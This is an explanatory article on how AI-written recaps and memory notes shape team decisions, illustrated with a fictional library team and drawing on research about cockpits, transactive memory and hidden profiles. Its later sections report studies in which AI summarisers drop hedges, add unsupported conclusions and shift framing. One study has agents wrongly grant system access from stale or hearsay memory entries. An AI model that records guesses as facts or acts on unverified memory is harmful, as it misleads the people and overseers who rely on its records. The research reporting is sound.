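# How AI-written text in team records affects group judgement and decisions

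## How does a group think with its written records?

A team record is any written store that a group shares and consults later, such as minutes, case notes, a chat channel, or a decision log, which lists what a group decided, who decided it, when and why. AI systems now write much of the text in these records, and people and other AI systems read it again when the next decision comes up. Most research on how groups use written records is older than these systems. It comes from studies of aircraft cockpits, radio kits and mock elections, and the researchers often paid little attention to one another's work.

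In an invented example, a town library has to leave its building for a year, and a team of four must choose between an empty bank on the high street and a school annexe for the temporary branch. Ruth manages the library, Tomasz runs the children's sessions, Ines looks after the computers and Paul the buildings. They meet for an hour in March. Ines remarks that the annexe probably has a working network connection, though she has only looked at the plans. An AI system transcribes the meeting and produces a recap (a summary of the discussion) that includes the line "The annexe has a network connection." Ruth files the recap in the shared folder. In April, while Ines is on holiday, the other three choose a site based on what they find in the folder.

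The team has completed one cycle of writing, storing, reading and deciding. The cycle starts again because the April decision also goes into the folder, and somebody will read it before signing the lease. Ines's "probably" is a hedge, a word that marks a statement as uncertain, and it was lost at the writing step. Nobody could restore it at the reading step because the one person who knew better was away. Although none of the three remembers anything about the network in April, the team in some sense does, through the folder.

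### The cockpit as a memory

Distributed cognition is the view that people and their tools remember and reason together, so researchers should study the whole system. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins applied this view to one small job that airline crews do on every landing. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, had watched crews on more than 100 flights. The aircraft he described is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

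An airliner's wing suits fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft gets too close to a stall, when the wing stops producing lift. Extending everything early would reduce the risk of a stall, but it puts heavy air loads on the flaps. So the crew has to match the wing's shape to the speed fairly exactly. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from flight to flight.

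About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight off the fuel panel, which is 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. That pilot then opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. The pilot posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot reads them back. Each pilot then slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.

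Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow and the needle moves down the dial towards the first bug. The flying pilot doesn't have to recall a number. When the needle nears a bug, that pilot calls for the next wing setting by name, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves a handle to the label with that name. On the final approach each pilot compares their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card. At 500 feet the pilot who is not flying calls out how many knots the aircraft is above or below its target, so that the flying pilot, whose eyes are fully occupied, can hear the figure.

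Both pilots may well know some of these speeds by heart, but, in Hutchins's words, "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory". The speed bug replaces recall with a different, easier task, which is seeing whether a needle is near a mark. Hutchins therefore thinks people are wrong to describe it, as they usually do, as a memory aid, since it doesn't improve anybody's recall. Similarly, a team that consults its minutes is interpreting a text rather than remembering the meeting better, and interpretation can go wrong in its own ways.

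Much then depends on the physical properties of each store. The crew cannot alter the printed booklet. Spoken speeds vanish once said, so the other pilot must be listening at that moment or miss them. The bugs stay in position for one approach, and hardly anything disturbs them. Hutchins emphasizes that the posted card shows the weight alongside the speeds. It therefore records a decision as well as numbers, and either pilot can check that decision against the fuel panel a few inches above.

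If the pilot had opened the booklet at the wrong card, the spoken speeds would still match the card, and the bugs on the left would still match the bugs on the right. Only the glance at the fuel panel would expose the mistake. Three people who agree in April that the annexe has a network connection are in the same position, because they all got it from the same line in the recap. The recap lacks provenance, that is, information on where a statement came from, so it does not show what that line is based on.

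Hutchins describes a procedure and doesn't test a hypothesis. Hutchins calls the account "somewhat stylized". It follows an airline's operations manual, and Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. The record it describes works, after decades of effort by regulators, manufacturers and airlines, and it contains numbers that somebody calculated in advance. Minutes, by contrast, are new each time, and a person or a machine has to write them from what people said.

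### Who knows what

Two pilots can look at one card, but a larger team with more to know usually divides the material among its members. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner, with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel, described how couples do this. One partner keeps track of the insurance, the other keeps track of family birthdays, and each knows to ask the other. A transactive memory system is a group's division of memory among its members, together with their knowledge of who knows what.

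Wegner (1987), in *Transactive Memory*, extended the idea to groups in general, using the stages psychologists use to describe one person's memory. In encoding, something new comes in and the members settle, often without discussion, who is responsible for it. In storage, that person remembers the information itself, and the others remember only a pointer, which is the subject and that person's name. In retrieval, a member follows the pointer and asks that person. Together, the pointers form the group's directory. In a later version, Wegner used three terms from computer networks: directory updating (learning who knows what), information allocation (passing a new item to the member whose field it is) and retrieval coordination (planning how to find an item, given who knows what).

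All four members of the library team knew that the network was Ines's area. The recap copied her remark into the folder but left out her name and the word "probably". The record therefore didn't show whom to ask, and in April nobody thought to message her.

In the classic experiment, *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in a group of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. Those who had learned in a group kept their partners, while those who had learned alone were given new ones. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. To check whether this was because their members liked each other more or tried harder, Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the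 groups for social as well as cognitive factors. They concluded that the benefit came mainly from transactive memory.

A follow-up by Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) bears more directly on records. They trained people separately, but gave some of the groups written information about how good each member was at the various parts of the job. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. A written record can therefore substitute for shared experience from a week earlier, at least when it lists who is good at what. Members still had to remember the instructions for the radio themselves.

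Written records can also interfere with how a group remembers. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) predicted that couples, who already have an unspoken division of memory, would remember less if someone imposed a different one. As they predicted, couples remembered more between them than pairs of strangers when left alone, but less than the strangers when the experimenters assigned each person a set of topics. A recap template that sorts a discussion under fixed headings, or assigns actions by job title, also imposes a scheme from outside, though the study didn't test anything like that.

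To measure transactive memory systems in real workplaces, later researchers have usually used a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis (2003). It covers three things: specialization (whether members know different things), credibility (whether they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (whether they work together smoothly). Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked these systems to better group performance. A known weakness of the questionnaire is that it records what members believe about the team, and a team can confidently agree on the wrong expert. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (Brandon and Hollingshead, 2004) therefore treats accuracy as separate from sharedness, the degree to which members agree about who knows what.

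### Agreeing, and being right

The idea of a shared mental model began around 1990, when Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert teams often coordinate with hardly any talk. They attributed this to members understanding the situation in the same way, which lets them predict each other. A shared mental model is this overlap in how team members understand their task, their equipment and one another. Transactive memory, by contrast, depends on members knowing different things. Researchers now mostly sort the content of shared mental models into taskwork (what has to happen, in what order, with what equipment) and teamwork (who does what and how the members interact).

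Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates complete a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. To measure mental models, they had each student, working alone, compare concepts from the task two at a time. A network algorithm then computed how far the two partners' patterns converged, once for the task and once for the team. Pairs whose models converged more went on to work together better and perform better. Convergence was linked to performance only through teamwork, since it had no further effect once the researchers accounted for how well a pair coordinated. The researchers measured convergence but did not manipulate it, so something else about the pairs could explain both the convergence and the better results.

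In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of shared mental models and transactive memory, which they grouped under the term "team cognition". Team cognition accounted for about 18 percent of the differences between teams in how well they worked together and about 14 percent of the differences in performance. After allowing for how cohesive a team was and how well it worked together, team cognition still accounted for an additional 7 percentage points of the differences in performance. Only four of the 65 studies looked at shared mental models and transactive memory in the same teams.

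It is unsettled whether knowledge that team members hold in common matters more than knowledge they divide among themselves, as in transactive memory. The 2010 analysis favoured divided knowledge. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) reran it in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* with 128 studies, nearly twice as many. The overall correlation with performance was 0.35 after correction for unreliable measurement, much as before. But common knowledge now correlated more strongly with performance than divided knowledge did (0.39 against 0.29), while divided knowledge still correlated more strongly with how well teams work together (0.44 against 0.32). The 0.44 is based on only 14 correlations, which varied enormously. It would be unwise to redesign a team's minutes on the basis of either ranking.

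Two people can share a model that is wrong, and none of these figures rules that out. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, how closely members' models match one another, from accuracy, how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's. Suppose Ruth and Paul both wrongly believe that the annexe has a network connection. Ruth orders twenty public computers and Paul books the electrician to fit sockets for them. Their work fits together without a phone call, and they would get full marks for similarity, but the computers will have no network to connect to when they arrive. Lim and Klein (2006) measured both properties in 71 military combat teams and found that each predicted how well a team performed. Similarity and accuracy probably tend to go together in a trained army unit, since the members learned their models from the same competent instructors. If the members of an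 office get their models from the same recap, those models will be similar but only as accurate as the recap.

### The facts that stay private

Another line of research examines what happens when team members pool their knowledge in a discussion, and the results are discouraging. A hidden profile is a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that different people hold privately. The table turns the library's choice into a hidden profile. In this version, every fact counts equally and the network connection really exists.

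| Fact in favour | Ruth | Tomasz | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annexe: lower rent | knows | knows | knows | knows |
| Annexe: the owner would extend the lease | knows | | | |
| Annexe: a large room for children's sessions | | knows | | |
| Annexe: a network connection | | | knows | |
| Annexe: a step-free entrance | | | | knows |
| Bank: on the high street | knows | knows | knows | knows |
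| Bank: free at once | knows | knows | knows | knows |
| Bank: parking behind the building | knows | knows | knows | knows |
| **Known for annexe / bank** | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |

Five facts favour the annexe and three favour the bank, but each member, honestly counting the facts they have, prefers the bank by three to two. A meeting should be useful here, because the four members can get the answer right only by putting their facts together.

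Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, built such a task around a student election. Groups of four university students read about three candidates and then met to pick the best one. Candidate A's full profile had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice on the full facts. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of A's bad ones. In one version, each member also saw all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. The members of each group together still had all the facts. The students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might have information they lacked.

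When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose A. When the facts were divided among the members, 18 percent of 38 groups did. Discussion, if anything, reinforced the error. In the version that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent afterwards. After discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points. They remembered no more of the winner's bad points, which their colleagues could have told them. The seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided each included at least two members who had leaned towards A from the start.

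Stasser and Titus explain this by biased sampling. A discussion usually covers only some of what the members know. A fact comes up only if someone who knows it thinks of it and mentions it, so facts that more people know are more likely to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, and *n* people know it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.4, a fact that only one member knows has a 40 percent chance of coming up, and a fact that all four know has an 87 percent chance. With the facts in the table, an average discussion brings out about 2.5 for the annexe and 2.6 for the bank, so the annexe loses its five-to-three lead before anyone has argued a case. The model also includes a second bias, which is that people tend to recall and mention what supports the option they already favour.

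"Best" is arguably a matter of taste here, and some students may have had good reasons to like B. Even with complete information, a third preferred someone other than A before discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) addressed this by explicitly rating every characteristic and paying people for choosing the optimal candidate. Preferences became much more uniform, but the groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Changing how people understand the task may help more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery to solve. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to determine the culprit did better than those that believed they had to make a judgement from insufficient evidence.

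Information that many members know also seems to count for more in the group's final judgement. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, had groups of three read short descriptions of students and estimate the students' grades, first individually and then together. They varied how many members had each piece of information. The more members who had it beforehand, the more it influenced the group's estimate, a pattern called the common-knowledge effect. *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* links the effect to the extra discussion that widely known information receives, but such information also affects members' individual judgements before they talk. If all three members know that a student skips classes, all three have already lowered their estimates of the student's grade when the discussion starts.

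Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best option than groups in which everybody had the full set. The decision depended more on how many of the unshared facts were mentioned than on how much of the discussion they filled. Whether groups met face to face or through a computer made no difference, so typing a discussion does not seem to solve the problem by itself. In *Information pooling*, an experiment by Winquist and Larson (1998), groups of three were asked to pick out an award-winning professor. They talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Outside hidden-profile tasks, sharing information matters less but is still linked to better performance. *Information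 Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, give the resulting correlation between information sharing and team performance as 0.42.

A complete written record is not sufficient for a good decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave people their own partial information about a set of job candidates, then had them read the protocol of a group discussion in which every fact came out. The readers were under no pressure to reach a consensus, yet they hardly ever found the best candidate. As the title indicates, the explanation is that people who have formed a preference rate the facts that fit it more highly than the facts that do not. Because the participants read alone, the experiment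 does not show what a group would decide with the same protocol.

### What a record should do for a group, and to it

These researchers' theories have fairly definite consequences for a team that decides from a written record, though some of those consequences conflict. None of the researchers had AI-written text in mind, and most did not study minutes.

On Hutchins's account, members use the record for work they would otherwise do in their heads, and this is mostly a gain. The library team can do its thinking in a quiet week in March and use the result in a hectic one in April. But a mistake made in writing the record reaches every reader in the same form. Having more readers does not make the mistake more likely to be caught unless one of them checks the plans or asks Ines. A record's quality therefore probably depends heavily on whether it visibly links to its sources, and only a little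 on how many people have approved it.

Transactive memory is a reason to include names in records. A record with "Ines, from the plans" beside the network connection maintains the group's directory of who knows what and extends it to a newcomer who has never met her. Without the name, people get the answer from the record and have no occasion to ask. Over a longer period, this would probably also affect allocation. If every new fact goes to the folder, no member has much reason to take charge of it, notice when it goes out of date or learn related things that nobody wrote down. The radio experiments lasted about a week and cannot confirm this.

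A record that everybody reads should also make the members' mental models more alike. Ruth and Paul need this to arrange deliveries and electricians. It is more dangerous when a team is choosing between two buildings, because the members' views converge whether or not the text is true, and to the members, agreeing because they read the same page feels much like agreeing because they looked into the matter.

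The hidden-profile research suggests that a recap can both preserve a discussion's bias and change which facts the group shares. An accurate recap of a biased discussion repeats the bias, and with the numbers above it would show the library team an even contest where the annexe should win comfortably. But a private fact that gets into the recap becomes known to everyone who reads it. In March one person knew about the step-free entrance, and in April everyone who has opened the folder knows about it. By the common-knowledge effect, it should then come up more readily and weigh more. Whoever or whatever writes the record therefore selects which private facts become shared. If Paul's entrance goes in and Tomasz's large room stays out, the second meeting will discuss wheelchair access at length and the children's sessions hardly at all.

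Promotion may also come too late. By April, Ruth, Tomasz and Paul have each privately preferred the bank for a month. If they respond like Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants, they will read about the lower rent and the step-free entrance in the recap, consider them minor, and still choose the bank.

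## How does AI text get into a team's record, and what changes on the way?

Ines's remark in March went through seven steps to become the line her colleagues read in April. Software picks up what people say or type (capture) and turns any speech into text (transcription). A system then chooses what to keep (selection) and rewrites it in fewer words (summarising). The result goes into a file or database (storage). Later a person or an AI system looks it up (retrieval), and it appears on a screen in a particular form (display). A typed discussion skips transcription, and a modern AI system often selects and summarises in one step.

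The table follows the remark all the way. Like the rest of the library example, the wording is fictional.

| After this step | The text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and transcription | Ines: "The annexe has probably got a network. I've only seen the plans, though." | Her doubtful tone of voice is gone |
| Selection | Ines: "The annexe has probably got a network." | The evidence is gone |
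| Summarising | "The annexe has a network connection." | "Probably" and her name are gone |
| Storage | "Annexe: network connection. March." | The discussion around it is gone; a date has appeared |
| Retrieval | The same line, in reply to "Which site can take the new computers?" | The line now answers a question that nobody put to Ines |
| Display | "The annexe has a network connection, so it can take the new computers." | A conclusion has appeared |

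A competent human secretary might make any one of these changes, and most of them make the record easier to use.

An older system shows the middle steps unusually clearly because it used a separate model for each. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 prototype that wrote recaps of work meetings at Microsoft. One model went through the transcript remark by remark and labelled some remarks as key points or action items. It saw each remark with only a little of the surrounding talk, roughly 80 words (106 tokens) in all. Another model then wrote a sentence or two about each labelled remark. If a remark became important only half an hour later, when someone built a plan on it, the label could not reflect that. Asthana and colleagues also warn that automatic transcription may fail to tell speakers apart, which complicates any list of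 who has to do what. Seven Microsoft employees tried the prototype on their own meetings, so today it is more useful for showing the process than as evidence of how well recaps work.

### Claude Tag, from message to memory

Slack is a workplace chat service organised into channels, where the replies to a message form a thread beneath it. On 23 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which adds its AI system Claude to a team's Slack channels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel, shared by everyone in it. Any member can give it a task by typing @Claude, and any other member can take over. It has persistent memory, which is text that an AI system saves from earlier work and rereads in later sessions. Anthropic says the earlier Claude app for Slack had no such memory. Moon (2026), in *Sorry, Slackbot. Claude is taking your job*, presented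 the launch as a threat to Slackbot, Slack's own assistant.

Claude can miss messages in a channel even when it is present. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that since August 2026, Claude has looked at all of a channel's messages to decide whether to join in unprompted. Before that, a simpler program judged each message on its own. But Anthropic notes that Claude stops reading a channel's main conversation once about 100 messages have arrived since it last posted there, and starts again when someone mentions it.

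Someone who tags Claude halfway down a thread also gives it only part of that thread. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Tag works*, gave the limit as the first 50 messages, so Claude could miss the newest replies in a long thread. People tend to propose things early in a thread and settle them late, so those 50 messages would include the proposals but leave out the outcome. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) describes a marketing employee who asked Claude to turn a Slack discussion into a document for customers, then noticed that missing messages had skewed the document's framing. She pasted in the fuller context, and the document went through four versions.

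Claude can also miss corrections. If someone edits a message in a thread where Claude is working, Claude receives a note with the old and new wording. But it gets no notification when someone deletes a reply, and it keeps the version it has already read. So if Ines wanted to withdraw her remark, she would have to post a new reply saying so.

Claude selects and summarises information when it writes its notes. It saves some facts because a member asks, and others, such as decisions made in the channel, on its own. Anthropic calls this memory "a curated note, not a transcript" and advises teams to keep saved instructions short, because long entries crowd out everything else. The advice is sensible, but hedges and sources make entries longer, so it probably favours entries that leave them out.

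A stored discussion exists in three places. The messages stay in Slack, Anthropic keeps a transcript of each of Claude's working sessions, and Claude's memory notes stay until someone deletes them. Anthropic warns that deleting a Slack message does not remove it from a transcript that already includes it. Each channel has its own notes, but from a public channel Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace, which it reads in every other channel. A colleague in another department may therefore receive a statement from a discussion they never saw.

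Claude reads the notes whenever it works in the channel, but the transcripts of earlier sessions are harder to retrieve. Claude can open them but cannot search their full text, so whoever asks has to name a period or a topic. People will probably go back to a transcript only when they already suspect that something is wrong.

Claude Tag preserves provenance best in how it displays messages. When Claude posts outside the conversation where someone gave it a task, a line under the message shows where it came from and whom Claude acted for. Memory notes are less visible, since members see them only if they ask Claude for a list. Anyone in the channel can correct an entry, and administrators can view, edit and delete memory, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* Entries a few weeks old may name a former owner or describe a convention the team has dropped, so Anthropic suggests a weekly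 review.

### Missing facts and extra ones

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in AI summaries of conversations. It separates omissions, such as a missed turn, from other errors, such as naming the wrong speaker, changing the meaning or adding outside material. It covers only chats between one person and an AI assistant, so there are just two speakers to mix up. Published error rates for AI recaps of real team meetings are scarce, and the closest recent measurement uses hospital notes.

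In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three AI models to turn 1,200 clinical documents into short summaries of the kind one clinician hands to the next. A program had marked 9,184 findings that the documents stated with some degree of certainty, such as "possible pneumonia". The summaries kept 50 to 55 percent of the marked findings when the models got a plain instruction, and 59 to 68 percent when the instruction also told them to stick to the source and preserve uncertain statements.

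These figures show that adding a few words to the instructions can change how much reaches the next reader. Any summary has to leave things out, though, and the figures don't separate trivial findings from vital ones. The models tested were GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All date from 2025 and none was its maker's strongest, so newer models may well keep more.

Newer systems still miss things. In another of Todorova's cases, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to read the Slack channels on incidents, support and product feedback, and to list every problem enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. About 50 minutes later, Claude posted 37 issues. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more, so the first list had covered at most 71 percent of the total. Every issue came with a link to its source thread, which lets a reader check the listed issues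 but doesn't help them find missing ones. The employee estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week by hand, if she had done it at all, so even the incomplete list was probably much better than nothing.

AI systems also add material. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four models rewrote citizens' contributions to a public consultation to make them clearer. Among 100 rewrites that human annotators had corrected, 72 percent of the errors were analysis or conclusions that were not in the original, although the prompt had told the models to add nothing. This figure does not show how often the models made errors, but it suggests that rewrites should be checked for additions. In the library's record, "so it can take the new computers" is this kind of addition, and a reader could easily miss it because it sounds reasonable.

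### Tone and emphasis

A summary can keep the main facts and still leave a different impression. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system that Claude is, summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86 percent of summaries were classified differently from their source.

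One model, Phi-3-mini, raises that average because it changed the class of 34.5 percent of the reviews. Without it, the average is 19 percent. The interviews resemble meetings more than the reviews do, and the other three models changed the class of a larger share of them, 22 to 25 percent. Most of the changes were modest, such as from negative to neutral or the reverse, and fewer than 1 percent of interviews flipped between positive and negative.

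A summary can be accurate even when the classifier labels it differently from the original text. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer begins by praising a tablet and ends by returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The negative summary is arguably accurate, since the reviewer sent the tablet back.

Alessa and colleagues also measured each summary's emphasis by comparing its meaning with that of the beginning, middle and end of its source. In 5.94 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. In a meeting summary, this would favour whoever spoke early. The researchers tried 18 remedies, but none fixed everything. For example, giving each third of the text an equal share of the summary improved one model's overall coverage of the reviews but doubled the share of summaries that favoured the beginning.

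All four models in the study (GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) are old, so 21.86 percent is not a reliable rate for the systems that write recaps today. The study also had no human readers, so the "cognitive bias in users" in its title is a prediction it did not test.

More capable models are not obviously more neutral. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, written by 27 systems. They counted a summary as framed if it interpreted the event, for instance by using evaluative words or assigning blame. One article reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. The human-written summary gave only that finding, while one system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

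Three GPT models voted on whether each summary framed its story, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the results using 320 summaries that experts had labelled. Human writers framed about 53 percent of political stories, and nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed more. On health and science, the human figure was 31 percent, and many of those models exceeded it. Model size does not seem to be the cause, since larger models within a family framed slightly less. Models with extra training on this collection of summaries also framed less than those without it.

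These systems are also older, and summarising an article in one sentence forces a choice of emphasis that a full page of minutes does not. But the opening of a recap still involves such a choice. Two recaps could list exactly the same facts, even if one opens with "Concerns remain about the annexe" and the other with "The annexe is cheaper".

### How a guess turns into a fact

Summarising speech removes many of its hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges. More formal expressions of doubt became somewhat more common in some set-ups, but not enough to make up for the loss.

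Du and colleagues report that when models wrote hospital summaries under the plain instruction, only 43 to 46 percent of the findings they included kept the source's level of certainty, and 38 to 42 percent became definite statements. Almost all the errors were towards greater certainty, and the models made a finding more doubtful than the source in only about 2 percent of cases. Telling them to preserve uncertainty cut the definite statements to between 24 and 29 percent. When asked, one of the models correctly classified the certainty of a short passage 78 percent of the time, so a failure to recognise hedges is probably not the cause. About a third of the marked items are plain negations ("no fracture"), so the percentages do not measure hedges alone.

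Memory systems go further by breaking a conversation into separate short statements, a step known as consolidation. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem. Developers add them to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks and make decisions) so that the agents can use facts from earlier conversations. The tests concern a fictional employee, Alice, and her access rights on a computer system. The levels of access, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner.

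Kwon gave each product five versions of a casual remark, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products stored all five as plain facts, without recording who had said them. A store that kept each message word for word never did this, because it rewrites nothing. With each of four different models doing the rewriting inside mem0, at least four of the five remarks became unqualified statements.

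Kwon uses "hedged" loosely for these remarks. They are offhand, but none contains "probably" or "I think", and the score of five out of five counts how often the speaker's identity was lost, not how often a stated doubt was. Results from a third product, Zep, suggest that the type of hedge matters. Zep did not turn "probably" into a flat fact in any of 12 cases, but it did turn a rumour into one in 11 of 12. One product might therefore keep Ines's "probably" and another might drop it. If Paul had passed on something he heard from the caretaker, it would be more likely to be recorded as fact.

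In the most realistic test, someone correctly mentioned early in a long conversation that Alice had become an admin. Unrelated talk followed, and Alice later went back to being a viewer. In half of the conversations, someone mentioned this change too, and both products updated their entries. In the other half, the change happened elsewhere and was never mentioned, and both products kept the promotion as a current fact every time. mem0's entry at least had a date, "around June 19, 2026". LangMem's had only "last week", which becomes more misleading over time.

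An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided on 16 requests for access in Alice's name. It wrongly granted none of them when the store had received the correction. When the store had not, it wrongly granted 11 (69%) with mem0's entries and 12 (75%) with LangMem's.

### Confident wording and its remedies

To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon left out the store and put various wordings of the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

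| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, from "a user" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "reportedly an admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
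| "probably an admin" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figure 0.81 recurs because any model that took Alice for an admin would grant that share of the test's requests. Naming a source made almost no difference, except that Haiku became more careful about a claim from "a user". Wording that expressed doubt made a large difference, though a smaller one for the three non-Anthropic models. Naming a source also made almost no difference when agents approved spending against an overstated budget.

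The word "reportedly" did little to make the models more cautious. Kwon read the reasons that three of the models gave for granting access on that wording. The reasons from GPT-4o mini and Llama never took the word into account. Sonnet granted access 19 times, even though its reasons mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of those cases. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across several hearsay wordings, so this weakness may lessen as models improve.

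All these readers are AI models, and each rate describes one set of hand-built cases. Kwon does not estimate how often such errors happen in real use. The findings about storage partly apply to people, since a person who opens the store sees the same flat sentence and gets no cue to doubt it. But that person may not act on it as readily. The agent had no other information, whereas a colleague might remember that Alice had changed jobs, or ring her.

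Labelling the stored claim as unverified mostly failed to prevent wrong decisions. Kwon added this label and repeated the access task, in which all five models had wrongly granted 77 percent of requests. Sonnet's rate fell to 18 percent and Haiku's to 33 percent, but Llama's fell only to 71 percent, and the label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the stored claim was correct, the label led Haiku to decline to decide 74 percent of the requests it could have settled. A blunter instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but only because the models stopped deciding anything.

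Kwon's explanation is that an expression of doubt works when it is part of the statement and fails when it is a separate label beside it. This may be right, but "recorded but never verified", which worked so well in the table, is worded very similarly to the label that failed, so the explanation needs a cleaner test.

Changing what goes into the store worked better. Kwon told the model that writes the stored facts to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". The rate of wrong grants on second-hand remarks fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The agent still decided correctly on firm statements from a proper source, so the instruction did not simply make everything sound doubtful.

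Letting agents check the memory against a second source, an official directory of access rights, worked better still. The three models in this test decided every request correctly. Kwon built the directory to be always accurate, however, and a team's second source would also have to be independent of the recap, as the annexe's plans are.

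## Which facts must a short record keep for a good decision?

If a recap leaves out facts the decision depends on, the library team can choose the wrong building, even when the recap keeps every hedge and every name and all its sentences are true.

### Four lines for eight facts

In the earlier library example of a hidden profile, everybody knows about the annexe's lower rent and the bank's three advantages. Each member also knows one of the annexe's four other advantages, which nobody else knows. In the meeting, Ruth speaks first, and each member in turn says everything they know, starting with the shared facts. The recap has room for four facts.

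A recap of the facts mentioned first will contain the rent, the high street, the immediate availability and the parking, all from Ruth. One of these favours the annexe and three favour the bank. A recap of the facts that the fewest people mentioned will contain the longer lease, the large room, the network connection and the step-free entrance, all of which favour the annexe.

Now suppose everyone knows all five of the annexe's advantages, while Tomasz, Ines and Paul each privately know a different one of the bank's three. The recap of first-mentioned facts fills up during Ruth's turn with four advantages of the annexe. The recap of the rarest facts includes all three of the bank's advantages and only one of the annexe's.

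| Facts in the recap | Most annexe facts private (annexe–bank) | All bank facts private (annexe–bank) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5–3 | 5–3 |
| The four mentioned first | 1–3 | 4–0 |
| The four rarest | 4–0 | 1–3 |
| Four at random, on average | 2.5–1.5 | 2.5–1.5 |

The ranking of the two rules has reversed. Averaged over both cases, each rule gives the annexe a lead of one fact, the same as picking facts at random. Random picks are also less erratic. Of the 70 possible sets of four facts, 35 favour the annexe, 30 are tied and 5 favour the bank. Keeping the rarest facts helps only if they support the better building, and nobody can know that without already knowing which building is better.

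### Hidden profiles for AI agents

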